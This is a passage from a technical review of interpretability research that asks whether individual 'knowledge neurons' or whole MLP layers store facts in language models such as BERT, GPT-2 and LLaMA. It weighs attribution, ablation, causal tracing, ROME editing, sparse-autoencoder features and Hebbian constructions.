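In a small trial, Dai and colleagues tried to change ten facts for each relation by editing neurons' output vectors. They excluded neurons shared by many facts with the same relation. From each remaining neuron's output vector, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one, an embedding being the vector that represents a word in the model. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. When they edited random neurons instead, the rates were 4.7% and 0%.

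*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* used perplexity to measure the effect on other facts. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. The paper reports increases of 8.4 for facts with the same relation and 7.2 for facts with other relations, compared with 10.1 and 4.3 for random neurons.

A successful edit doesn't show that the neuron held the old fact. Writing a new answer into the output vector of any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt would push the model towards that answer. Random neurons are mostly less active, so editing them may fail for that reason alone. Editing other strongly active neurons would have been a better control.

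In a second trial, the researchers tried to erase a whole relation by setting the output vectors of its 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero.

| Relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

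The effect was mostly confined to the chosen relation, but "erasing" overstates it. For citizenship, the average probability of the right answer fell from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. For place of birth, that probability was only 1 in 1,450 beforehand, so BERT contained little knowledge to erase.

### From a shift in probability to storage

Dai and colleagues found that a few neurons shift the probability of a correct answer. They often word their claims carefully, saying that the neurons "express" facts and describing the editing trials as preliminary. They began with the hypothesis that MLP layers store the facts, and none of their tests compared it with an alternative. Several later papers nevertheless cite the study as showing that neurons store knowledge.

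Alternatively, the neurons may only relay the answer. BERT has to use attention to bring information about Ireland to the position of the blank, and most of the neurons are in the top layers, where attention may have already done much of this. Suppression may not have the same effect in other models, since *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that zeroing the top 20 such neurons in a different language model raised the answer's probability by 8 percentage points.

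### Neurons shared between languages

If a model stored each fact in one place, it should use the same neurons for that fact in every language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They used a modified attribution method to find the knowledge neurons for a fact in English and in Chinese, and called the neurons found in both languages language-independent knowledge neurons. These were mainly in the last one or two layers.

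Chen and colleagues tested the neurons by suppressing or amplifying them, then divided the change in the fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's probability. Each score in the table is the sum of the ratios for suppressing and amplifying, so a higher score means a more specific effect.

| Neurons changed | BERT, English | BERT, Chinese | GPT, English | GPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
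| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 7.18 | 2.54 | 8.87 |
| Those of the other language | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| Those of each language in turn | 3.80 | 4.09 | 4.29 | 3.65 |

Changing the shared neurons worked much better than changing the other language's neurons for Chinese facts, but only slightly better for English ones. Chen and colleagues emphasise that it also worked better than changing both languages' neurons in turn, but this was true only for Chinese facts. For English facts, it worked less well.

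"Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons" describes the neurons shared between languages as storing facts in a form that transcends language. However, the method keeps only these shared neurons and sets aside those it found for one language alone. Those neurons also passed the test for knowledge neurons, so by the same standard a fact is stored partly in different places in different languages.

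The location of the shared neurons is also uncertain. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024), which selects neurons by tracking their activations, finds them mostly in the middle layers and the last layer. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) criticises earlier work for locating neurons imprecisely and for covering only English and Chinese.

### Different neurons for the same fact

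Chen and colleagues (2023) also report pairs of knowledge neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppressing either neuron hardly changes the answer's probability, but suppressing both lowers it considerably. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function. They distinguish degeneracy from redundancy because each neuron may also serve other facts, so deleting one could impair recall of those facts. They searched only for pairs because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional neuron.

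They conclude that both neurons in a pair store the fact, but the same pattern can arise when neither stores it alone. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the probability of the right one is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the right answer's score minus the other's. Without the two neurons d is −3, and each neuron adds 6. The probability is over 99.9% with both neurons, 95% with one and 5% with neither. Each neuron raises the right answer's score, but neither has to contain a copy of the fact to do this.

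The pairs also seem to be less specific than their name suggests. Chen and colleagues judged whether a statement was true using the activations of degenerate neurons found for other facts with the same relation. For multilingual BERT in English, this gave an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for asking the model directly. If neurons found for facts about some capitals help to check facts about others, they can't be tied to a single fact.

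A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), allowed groups of any size and formed them using the strength of the connections between neurons. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with two groups, suppressing one group lowered the probability by 7.9% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%, far more than twice as much. This is good evidence that the groups compensate for each other. In the same comparison, suppressing everything the 2023 method had identified lowered the probability by only 0.9%.

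Dai and colleagues scored neurons one at a time, so the four or so they found for a fact may be only the ones that no other neuron can substitute for.

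## Do knowledge neurons store facts?

Dai and colleagues selected neurons by how much each one raises the probability of the right answer, but a neuron can do that without storing the fact. Suppose three neurons each add 0.10 to the probability of "Dublin" on "The capital of Ireland is ___". They have the same attribution score, though they may do different things.

| What the neuron responds to | What it promotes | Does it hold the fact? |
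|---|---|---|
| A question about Ireland's capital | "Dublin" | Yes |
| A signal for "Dublin" that earlier layers have already produced | "Dublin" | No, it repeats an answer that other parts worked out |
| Any question whose answer is a capital | The names of all capitals | No, it only narrows the choice |

The third neuron helps by promoting all capitals, which takes probability away from words such as "beautiful". Most of that probability goes to Dublin because other parts of the model already make Dublin more likely than Paris or Rome.

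Suppressing or amplifying the neurons would not distinguish them either, because these tests also measure only the effect on the answer. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what input each neuron receives. Removing the signal for "Dublin" from the stream would stop the second neuron from firing, but the first would still fire and supply the answer. If the question were about France instead, the third neuron would fire as strongly as before, but the first would not.

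### The same method applied to grammar

If the attribution method detects stored facts, its results should differ when the missing word doesn't depend on a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only by a single error in one of the sentences. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is right and "that" is wrong. They put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 sentences, then searched for neurons using the same thresholds as Dai and colleagues.

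One neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers passed for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in the eleventh layer, passed for most combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with "these" or "those". Niu and colleagues conclude that the grammatical number of determiners depends on just two neurons.

Their full results are less clear-cut. A third neuron passed for about nine in ten combinations with "this" and "that", but they left it out because it also passed for 3% of those with "these". When the blank was the noun, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___", they list more than 20 neurons each for the singular and the plural.

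The plural neuron seems to be involved in grammatical number. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of every plural modifier tested, including "two", "several" and "various", which were not used in the search for the neuron. It also raised the probability of most singular modifiers, such as "one" and "every". Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker effect.

However, BERT rarely changed its choice. It preferred the right determiner in 100% of the sentence pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. In three variants of the test (with irregular nouns, an added adjective, or both), accuracy dropped by only 2.0 to 2.7 points.

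BERT's choice between two words can stay the same even when their probabilities change a lot. If "those" falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and "that" rises from 0.01 to 0.05, "those" is still far more probable. The drop of 5.2 points therefore shows that BERT can usually choose correctly without these neurons, but they may still contribute a lot to the probabilities.

For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which Yao and colleagues measured how often editing knowledge neurons makes a model give the intended new answer. The tests used two larger language models and two collections of facts.

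| Model | ZsRE facts | CounterFact facts |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 22.51% | 47.86% |
| GPT-J | 11.34% | 1.66% |

Dai and colleagues' edits to BERT had succeeded in 34.4% of cases, which is within this range. Niu and colleagues consider such rates too low to support the knowledge-neuron thesis. The method is a poor way to edit facts if it fails this often, but an edit can fail even if it targets the right neurons, for example because it changes their output vectors too little.

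### Does the grammar result rule out knowledge?

Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which affect what words the model produces but do not amount to knowledge. One of their reasons is that the attribution method gives similar results for facts and grammar. In BERT, it finds the neurons for both mostly in the top layers.

They also measured how similar the attribution scores are across prompts, on a scale where 1 means that every prompt gives the same pattern. In BERT, eight tests of determiner agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for 34 factual relations. In GPT-2, however, the four agreement tests that suited the model scored between 0.15 and 0.24, lower than all the factual relations.

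Even where the likeness holds, the neurons could still store knowledge. A model has to learn from text that "horses" goes with "those" and store this in its weights, just as it does with the capital of Ireland. If MLP neurons stored both, the method would find neurons for both.

The grammar result does undermine one argument for a special store of facts. The method finds a handful of neurons for many kinds of prediction, so finding a handful for a fact is no evidence of such a store. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) provides an even clearer case, using the method to find neurons for each letter position when a model spells out a token. For example, a neuron counts as a knowledge neuron for the third letter if it is among the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. Because the third letter varies from token to token, such a neuron can't hold the spelling of any particular token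 and at most helps the model produce third letters in general.

Niu and colleagues' other reason is that the plural neuron also affects words that do not require a plural. Suppressing it made "scattered" less likely, although that word is only more common with plural nouns, and "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Words such as "any", "all" and "unified" showed similar but smaller shifts. The researchers infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

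But a neuron that responded only to whether the noun was plural could have the same effect. A good predictor should assign "scattered" a higher probability before a plural noun, because the word is more common there. Testing singular nouns that often follow "scattered" could distinguish the two explanations. If the neuron also fired for those nouns, the result would favour Niu and colleagues' reading.

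### Edits that do not carry over

Niu and colleagues also tested whether edited facts carry over to equivalent statements, as people expect of knowledge. They made the edits with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in a single MLP layer. In the test they call symmetry, for example, they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "Canada" than to "Italy" as the next word after "Rome is the capital of". In the synonym test, they changed a person's field from philosophy to linguistics, then checked whether "linguist" was more likely than "philosopher" as the model's description of that person.

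| Model | Test | Edit works on its own prompt | Edit carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, editing "is the capital of" | 96.37% | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, editing "the capital of … is" | 99.79% | 25.17% |
| GPT-2 XL | Synonym | 99.82% | 52.35% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry, editing "is the capital of" | 100% | 33.40% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry, editing "the capital of … is" | 100% | 33.64% |
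| LLaMA-2 7B | Synonym | 100% | 58.36% |

The gap between the last two columns is large, but the symmetry test requires more than the edit states. Changing Canada's capital to Rome doesn't imply that Rome is no longer Italy's capital. A model may also store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case an edit could completely replace one and leave the other unchanged.

The synonym scores are hard to interpret because Niu and colleagues give no baseline for the unedited models. A model that had no information about a person might rank the new occupation higher about half the time by chance.

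These results are good evidence that a ROME edit changes only part of what a person would mean by "the fact". They don't show that the MLP weights hold no facts. They also provide little evidence about individual neurons, since ROME does not select neurons by attribution.

### Different wordings, different neurons

If a fact has its own neurons, a model should use the same neurons for every wording of the question. Dai and colleagues built this assumption into their method by keeping only neurons that many wordings shared. Chen and colleagues tested the assumption in *Knowledge Localization* by identifying neurons separately for each wording of 27,610 facts.

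For each fact, they divided the number of neurons that appeared for more than one wording by the number that appeared for any wording. If three wordings have four neurons each, and only one neuron appears twice, the score is 1/11, or 0.09. They classed facts that scored below 0.1 as inconsistent. They used three attribution methods, including that of Dai and colleagues, to make sure that the result did not depend on one method.

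| Model | Inconsistent by Dai and colleagues' method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of the other facts, by Dai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, but a higher one would only class more facts as inconsistent. Even for the facts that passed, different wordings had few neurons in common.

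The researchers then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the success score was 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40. But it also more than doubled perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

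Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. They suggest that a model can have several sets of neurons for one fact, and that attention selects the set that suits the wording. To test this, they weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt. The neurons for that wording became less active, while those for other wordings and randomly chosen neurons hardly changed. This result fits the proposal, but it is weak evidence that the neurons store facts, because any MLP neuron that depends on context relies on attention to supply it, whether or not the neuron stores part of a fact.

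Dai and colleagues could best reply that the consistency score includes neurons their filter would have removed. They expected each wording of a fact to bring in some neurons of its own. Suppose a fact has nine wordings. All nine share four neurons, and each has five more of its own. The score is then 4/49, or 0.08, so the fact counts as inconsistent even though it has about as many shared neurons as Dai and colleagues reported for the average fact.

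An improved editing method in the same paper supports this reply. It favours neurons with a high average score across all wordings and penalises those whose score varies. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons it selected for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the success score on other wordings rose from 0.04 to 0.30, and perplexity increased by only 9%. Some of these facts therefore seem to have neurons that matter for several wordings. Either way, the evidence counts against the stronger claim that a small fixed set of neurons accounts for the model's recall of a fact.

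### The same neurons for almost every fact

Peter Balogh's *Darkness Visible*, a preprint from April 2026, reports too much overlap between different facts, whereas Chen and colleagues found too little between wordings of the same fact.

He studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, where he had identified a group of 27 neurons that he calls a routing circuit. Seven of them are active on most text, and the number active together indicates how predictable the text is. Five of the other 20 almost always fire together and push the output towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and".

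Balogh applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts and listed the 20 top-scoring neurons in this layer for each prompt. On average, 7.3 neurons on each list belonged to the routing circuit, whereas 20 randomly chosen neurons would include about 0.18 from the circuit. Eight neurons each appeared on at least 16 of the 20 lists. If these neurons held particular facts, the lists for "Paris" and "Jupiter" should have overlapped much less. Balogh acknowledges that the comparison with random neurons exaggerates the overlap with the routing circuit, because routing neurons affect most predictions and the method selects neurons with large effects.

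The lists published by Niu and colleagues provide some independent support. Four of the eight recurring neurons also appear in their lists of grammar neurons in GPT-2, three for the choice of "himself" and one for singular verbs. These four neurons therefore have high scores for both facts and grammar.

Balogh then set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, hardly changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. His explanation is that attention has already brought the answer into the residual stream by the last layer, and that the neurons shift probability from the answer to common words.

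This result is strange for neurons chosen by attribution, because removing neurons with high positive scores should normally make the answer less likely. The neurons might interact in a way that reverses the effect. More probably, the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, which had been making the answer less likely. Balogh doesn't state whether his ranking took the sign of the scores into account. Dai and colleagues' threshold would have excluded every neuron with a negative score, so some of the neurons Balogh removed may not be knowledge neurons in their sense.

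The two studies also differ in most other respects.

| | Dai and colleagues | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, which sees the text on both sides of the blank | GPT-2 small, which sees only the text before it |
| Layers searched | All 12 | The last |
| Material | 27,738 facts with about nine wordings each | 20 prompts |
| Neurons selected | About four per fact | 20 per prompt |
| Filter for wording | Yes | None described |
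| Overlap | 0.09 neurons shared by two facts with different relations | Eight neurons on at least 16 of 20 lists |
| Effect of zeroing on the answer's probability | 29% lower, relative to its original value | 8.0 percentage points higher |

Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or only route them. Unrelated facts in BERT share very few knowledge neurons, which suggests that Dai and colleagues found something more specific than a general routing circuit.

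The choice of layer is another limitation. *ACE* (2025) reports relatively low activation in the final layers of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and concludes that these layers mostly generate output and do not store knowledge. If the same is true of GPT-2, a test of the last layer could not find stored facts even if the middle layers stored many.

Two further experiments address storage more directly. In one, Balogh added up what the neurons outside the routing circuit write to the residual stream, leaving out the answer already in the stream. The correct word was among the ten words these neurons promoted most in only 18 of 160 prompts, and in none of the 15 about capitals. The successes were mostly highly constrained phrases, such as "300,000 km per", which the model completes with "second". This is reasonable evidence that the last layer does not supply capitals by itself.

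In the other experiment, Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. If the neurons had carried "Paris", copying their values from a question about France into one about Germany should have made "Paris" more likely. The probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. This is a better test of what the neurons carry than setting them to zero, because both prompts are the same kind of question. But Balogh tried only five pairs of countries and treats the result as an illustration.

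### Where the method remains useful

For many uses of the attribution method, it matters little whether the neurons it finds store anything, as long as changing them has the intended effect on the model's output. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the method to find neurons associated with a model's knowledge of social bias, then amplifies them to make the model's answers less biased. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares it with other methods for choosing which parts of a model to update, and describes the neurons as affecting how knowledge is expressed. Chen and colleagues still use neurons as their unit of analysis, arguing that neurons are the most natural unit and make results easier to check and apply.

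Defenders of the storage claim can also attribute small effects of suppression to degenerate knowledge neurons, which compensate for one another. This explanation makes the claim harder to test. If they take a large effect to show that the suppressed neurons hold the fact, and a small effect to show that other neurons hold it too, no suppression result could count against the claim.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a broader test, in which researchers could remove most MLP neurons without significantly changing a model's predictions on tasks such as fact checking and question answering. According to the paper, this result contradicts the assumption that these neurons hold most of a model's knowledge. The result suggests that most of them are unnecessary for those tasks, but the few that remain could still hold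 the relevant facts.

### What evidence would show storage?

The most direct check is to put information in a known place and see whether a method finds it. Chang and colleagues did this in 2024 with the INJ benchmark, training a small, chosen set of a model's weights to memorise a text. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), integrated gradients were among the methods that located such information well. Attribution can therefore find stored information when a few neurons hold it.

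This doesn't show that ordinary training puts facts in a few neurons. A second benchmark, DEL, tests whether removing the neurons a method selects makes a model forget a text it had memorised. None of the methods could do this without also damaging the model's memory of other texts. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) takes these results to suggest that neurons' functions are intertwined. A memorised passage is also not quite the same as a fact, which a model should be able to express in words it has never seen.

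To establish that neurons store a fact the model learned in ordinary training, researchers would first have to show that the neurons' input does not already contain the answer. In the Dublin example, they could remove any signal for "Dublin" from the residual stream just before the neurons and check whether the neurons put it back. The neurons should restore the signal when the prompt is about Ireland but not when it is about France, and they should also do so for wordings that were not used to select them.

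A stronger test would compare copies of a model from before and after it learned a fact. If a few neurons store the fact, restoring their old weights should remove it without removing anything else the model learned in the meantime. Copying only their new weights into the older model should add the fact, as long as the rest of the network didn't change so much between the two copies that the older model can't use them. If these swaps worked only with the weights of thousands of neurons, the layer might still store the fact, but no small set of knowledge neurons would.

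## Where in a language model are facts held?

A simple count suggests that neurons have to share facts, which is one reason to look for facts in whole layers as well as in small sets of neurons.

### More facts than neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, illustrate the count with Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. It has 26 layers with 9,216 MLP neurons each, about 240,000 in all, and was trained on roughly two trillion tokens. If the model learned more than 240,000 facts, it can't have a separate neuron for each one. It seems very likely that it learned that many, although the number of training tokens doesn't prove it, because tokens are not facts.

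Some facts must share neurons even in the smaller collection that Dai and colleagues tested on BERT. At 4.13 neurons per fact, the 27,738 facts would need about 115,000 neurons if none were shared, but BERT has only 36,864.

The count rules out a separate neuron for every fact, but not a separate combination of neurons. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick four neurons out of 240,000, so each fact could have its own set of four even if every neuron belonged to many sets. This argument therefore doesn't refute the knowledge-neuron thesis, which is about small sets. But ablating one fact's neurons would also affect other facts that use them, so a single fact could not be removed cleanly.

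### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts by layer and token position instead of by neuron. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its internal states.
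2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the model then computes as usual.

The effect of a state is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". A large effect shows that the state is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

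Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only what MLP layers had added around this position, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

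GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its state at "Needle" can't depend on the later words "is in downtown". That state must therefore carry information about the Space Needle that is useful for answering several questions, including where it is.

Tracing also reveals little about individual neurons. Experimenters usually restore MLP outputs in several neighbouring layers at once, often ten, and each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons. The method can indicate that a group of layers is involved, but not how much each of their tens of thousands of neurons contributes.

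### From the subject to the answer

To find out whether the MLP layers look up the answer or only pass it along, Meng and colleagues again restored a clean state at the subject's last token, but this time they held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had hardly any effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. They found no such contrast when they froze the attention layers instead. It seems that the lower states identify the subject and the middle MLP layers add the information that the answer depends on.

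Meng et al. (2022) concluded that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and add them up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes recall in three stages. First, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", then reaches the prompt's last token. Finally, attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation and move it to the prompt's last token.

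In this account, attention does more than copy information. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract the attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. If so, some factual knowledge lies outside the MLP layers, and a search of MLP neurons alone, like that of Dai and colleagues, would miss it.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts with ROME. ROME uses the activations of all the neurons in one MLP layer, at the subject's last token, as a key, so it doesn't require any single neuron to hold the fact. It then changes the layer's output weights so that this key produces a new output vector. On one collection of facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. They took this as support for the claim that middle MLP layers can store facts.

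If tracing finds the layers where a fact is stored, edits to those layers should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of the edit. They measured success as the share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

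The two were almost unrelated. Their correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, which ROME uses by default in this model. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict.

| Information used | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

If we know which layer is being edited, also knowing where tracing located the fact barely helps us predict whether the edit will work. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 still worked.

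These numbers make the case against tracing look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The last layer's poor results probably account for much of the 0.947. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

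Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Many layers could then store a given fact, although only some do. They still think tracing is informative about where a model carries factual information, including how important the subject's last token is. But ROME's success gives their account little support, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues' edits don't show that knowledge neurons held the old facts.

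### An attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

If early and middle MLP layers do look up facts, their neurons might do so in a way that people can follow. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated this by studying how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The model had to complete prompts about well-known athletes with baseball, basketball or American football. The task is narrow, but it requires a lookup. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to combine the two names.

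The researchers first reduced the problem to a small part of the model. Attention in the first layers combines the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. Five early MLP layers then turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete's sport, which a linear probe can read. Later attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. The researchers isolated the five MLP layers and gave them the sum of separate vectors for the name's tokens. This reduced model still got the sport right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

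They then tested ideas about how the roughly 50,000 neurons in these layers do it. The simplest was that individual neurons respond to whole names. One neuron might fire only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and directly promote basketball. Another idea was that the earlier of the five layers turn each name into a distinctive pattern, as a hash function does in computing, and the later ones look up the sport from that pattern. Neither idea held up in its simple form.

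Nanda and colleagues thought they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. They came to think that pure memorisation may have no intermediate steps to understand. An athlete's name indicates almost nothing about their sport, so a network that memorises which athlete plays which sport doesn't need any concept between the name and the answer. Researchers could still study the lookup's inputs and outputs while treating the neurons in between as a black box.

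One failed attempt doesn't rule out an explanation at the level of neurons. But the conditions were unusually favourable, with a single relation, three possible answers and a part of the model that did the task by itself. Explaining how a model looks up facts in general would be much harder.

### Are features a better unit than neurons?

If a fact lies along a direction that spans many neurons, a method that finds such directions should work better than one that selects neurons. Chen and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the directions. They selected the most active SAE features for each fact and compared them with knowledge neurons chosen by the attribution method from their 2023 paper.

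They measured how much ablation lowered the probability of the right answer and had GPT-4o-mini write and test descriptions of the units, much as in OpenAI's method. For a third test, they trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as phone numbers, and then tried to erase them by setting weights to zero. The table gives approximate results for neurons and for features of the residual stream after the MLP layer, which performed best overall.

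| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in answer's probability, all selected units ablated | 85% | 45% |
| Fall in answer's probability, one unit ablated | 60% | 20% |
| Interpretability score (1 is best) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Private fact erased | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Private fact erased for other wordings | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The ablation results are hard to compare because the two procedures differ. For neurons, the researchers set the activations to zero. For features, they replaced all of a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the chosen features. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and its errors alone can lower the answer's probability. A proper control would insert the reconstruction with no features removed, but the paper doesn't describe one, so it is unclear how much of the 60% drop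 comes from removing a single feature.

The features in the table also come from the residual stream, which contains the contributions of all earlier layers, while a neuron contributes only to its own layer's output. This difference matters less, because removing SAE features of the MLP activations themselves reduced the probability by nearly 80%. But each of those features still spans many neurons. Removing one can change thousands of activations, so it is a larger intervention than removing one neuron.

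The erasure test has a similar problem. To erase a neuron, Chen and colleagues set its whole output vector to zero. To erase a feature, they removed only the individual weights that the feature seemed to affect strongly. Erasing features did less damage to unrelated answers, but some of that difference may come from the finer editing, which one could also apply to neurons. A fairer test would remove the same number of weights in both cases.

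The interpretability scores don't depend on ablation or editing, so they are better evidence for features. But they come from only six examples per unit, three of which strongly activated it, and such a small test can miss many errors. SAE features probably describe facts more cleanly than neurons, but these experiments don't show how large the advantage is.

### How shared neurons can store separate facts

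In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how a layer can keep facts apart even when they all share its neurons. They construct such layers directly, without training. Their method is Hebbian, meaning it links inputs and outputs in proportion to how active they are together. The neurons' input weights are random, so no neuron is designed to detect anything in particular. To set a neuron's output vector, the method multiplies each fact's answer vector by the neuron's activation on that fact's subject, then sums the results over all the facts.

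Two neurons are enough to store three facts this way, for example, when their activations form the same triangle as the three features at the start of this report and the vectors for the three capitals are at right angles to one another.

| Question about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | Paris |
| Germany | −0.5 | 0.87 | Berlin |
| Italy | −0.5 | −0.87 | Rome |

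The output vector of neuron 1 is then Paris − 0.5 Berlin − 0.5 Rome, and that of neuron 2 is 0.87 Berlin − 0.87 Rome. For Germany, multiplying each vector by its neuron's activation and adding the results gives a score of about 1 for Berlin and −0.5 for each of the other cities. The other two questions work the same way.

An ablation test on this layer would be misleading. Removing neuron 1 eliminates the answer for France but leaves the answers for Germany and Italy correct. A researcher would probably conclude that neuron 1 stores only the capital of France, though the neuron's output vector also contains part of the other two facts. Removing neuron 2 leaves the answer for France correct, but Berlin and Rome are then tied for both Germany and Italy.

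In larger layers, the right answer competes with small contributions from all the other facts. Garcia and colleagues calculate how far the right answer's score stays ahead of any other answer. When subjects and answers point in random directions, this margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

Here F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of input dimensions, and C a constant. Storing more facts in the layer increases the interference between them, and adding neurons or dimensions reduces it. To keep the margin above zero, m × d has to grow in proportion to F log F. The number of weights is proportional to m × d, so it has to grow at the same rate.

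A second counting argument shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If each of F subjects can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts. A layer with W weights of b bits each has only 2^(bW) possible settings, so it needs at least F log₂V / b weights to have a different setting for every possible set of facts. This limit depends on the number of weights, not neurons, and a single neuron has hundreds or thousands of weights.

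Garcia and colleagues trained an MLP layer with 512 neurons and 256 input dimensions to store who wrote each of 16,384 books, and it got over 99.9% of them right. There were 32 times as many facts as neurons, so the neurons had to share facts. The layer used about 24 weights per fact, while a layer with a separate neuron for each book would need 768. Their constructed layers are less efficient than trained ones, and even the best one needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights.

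A layer also has to work inside a transformer, where attention supplies a slightly noisy version of the subject. Garcia and colleagues found that a barely positive margin is not enough, because the noise can make a wrong answer score highest. With a larger margin, a one-layer transformer could use the stored facts. When they replaced its MLP layer with one trained on a revised list of authors, the transformer gave the new answers without further training. This is direct evidence that the layer held the facts, though they had designed the transformer to rely on it.

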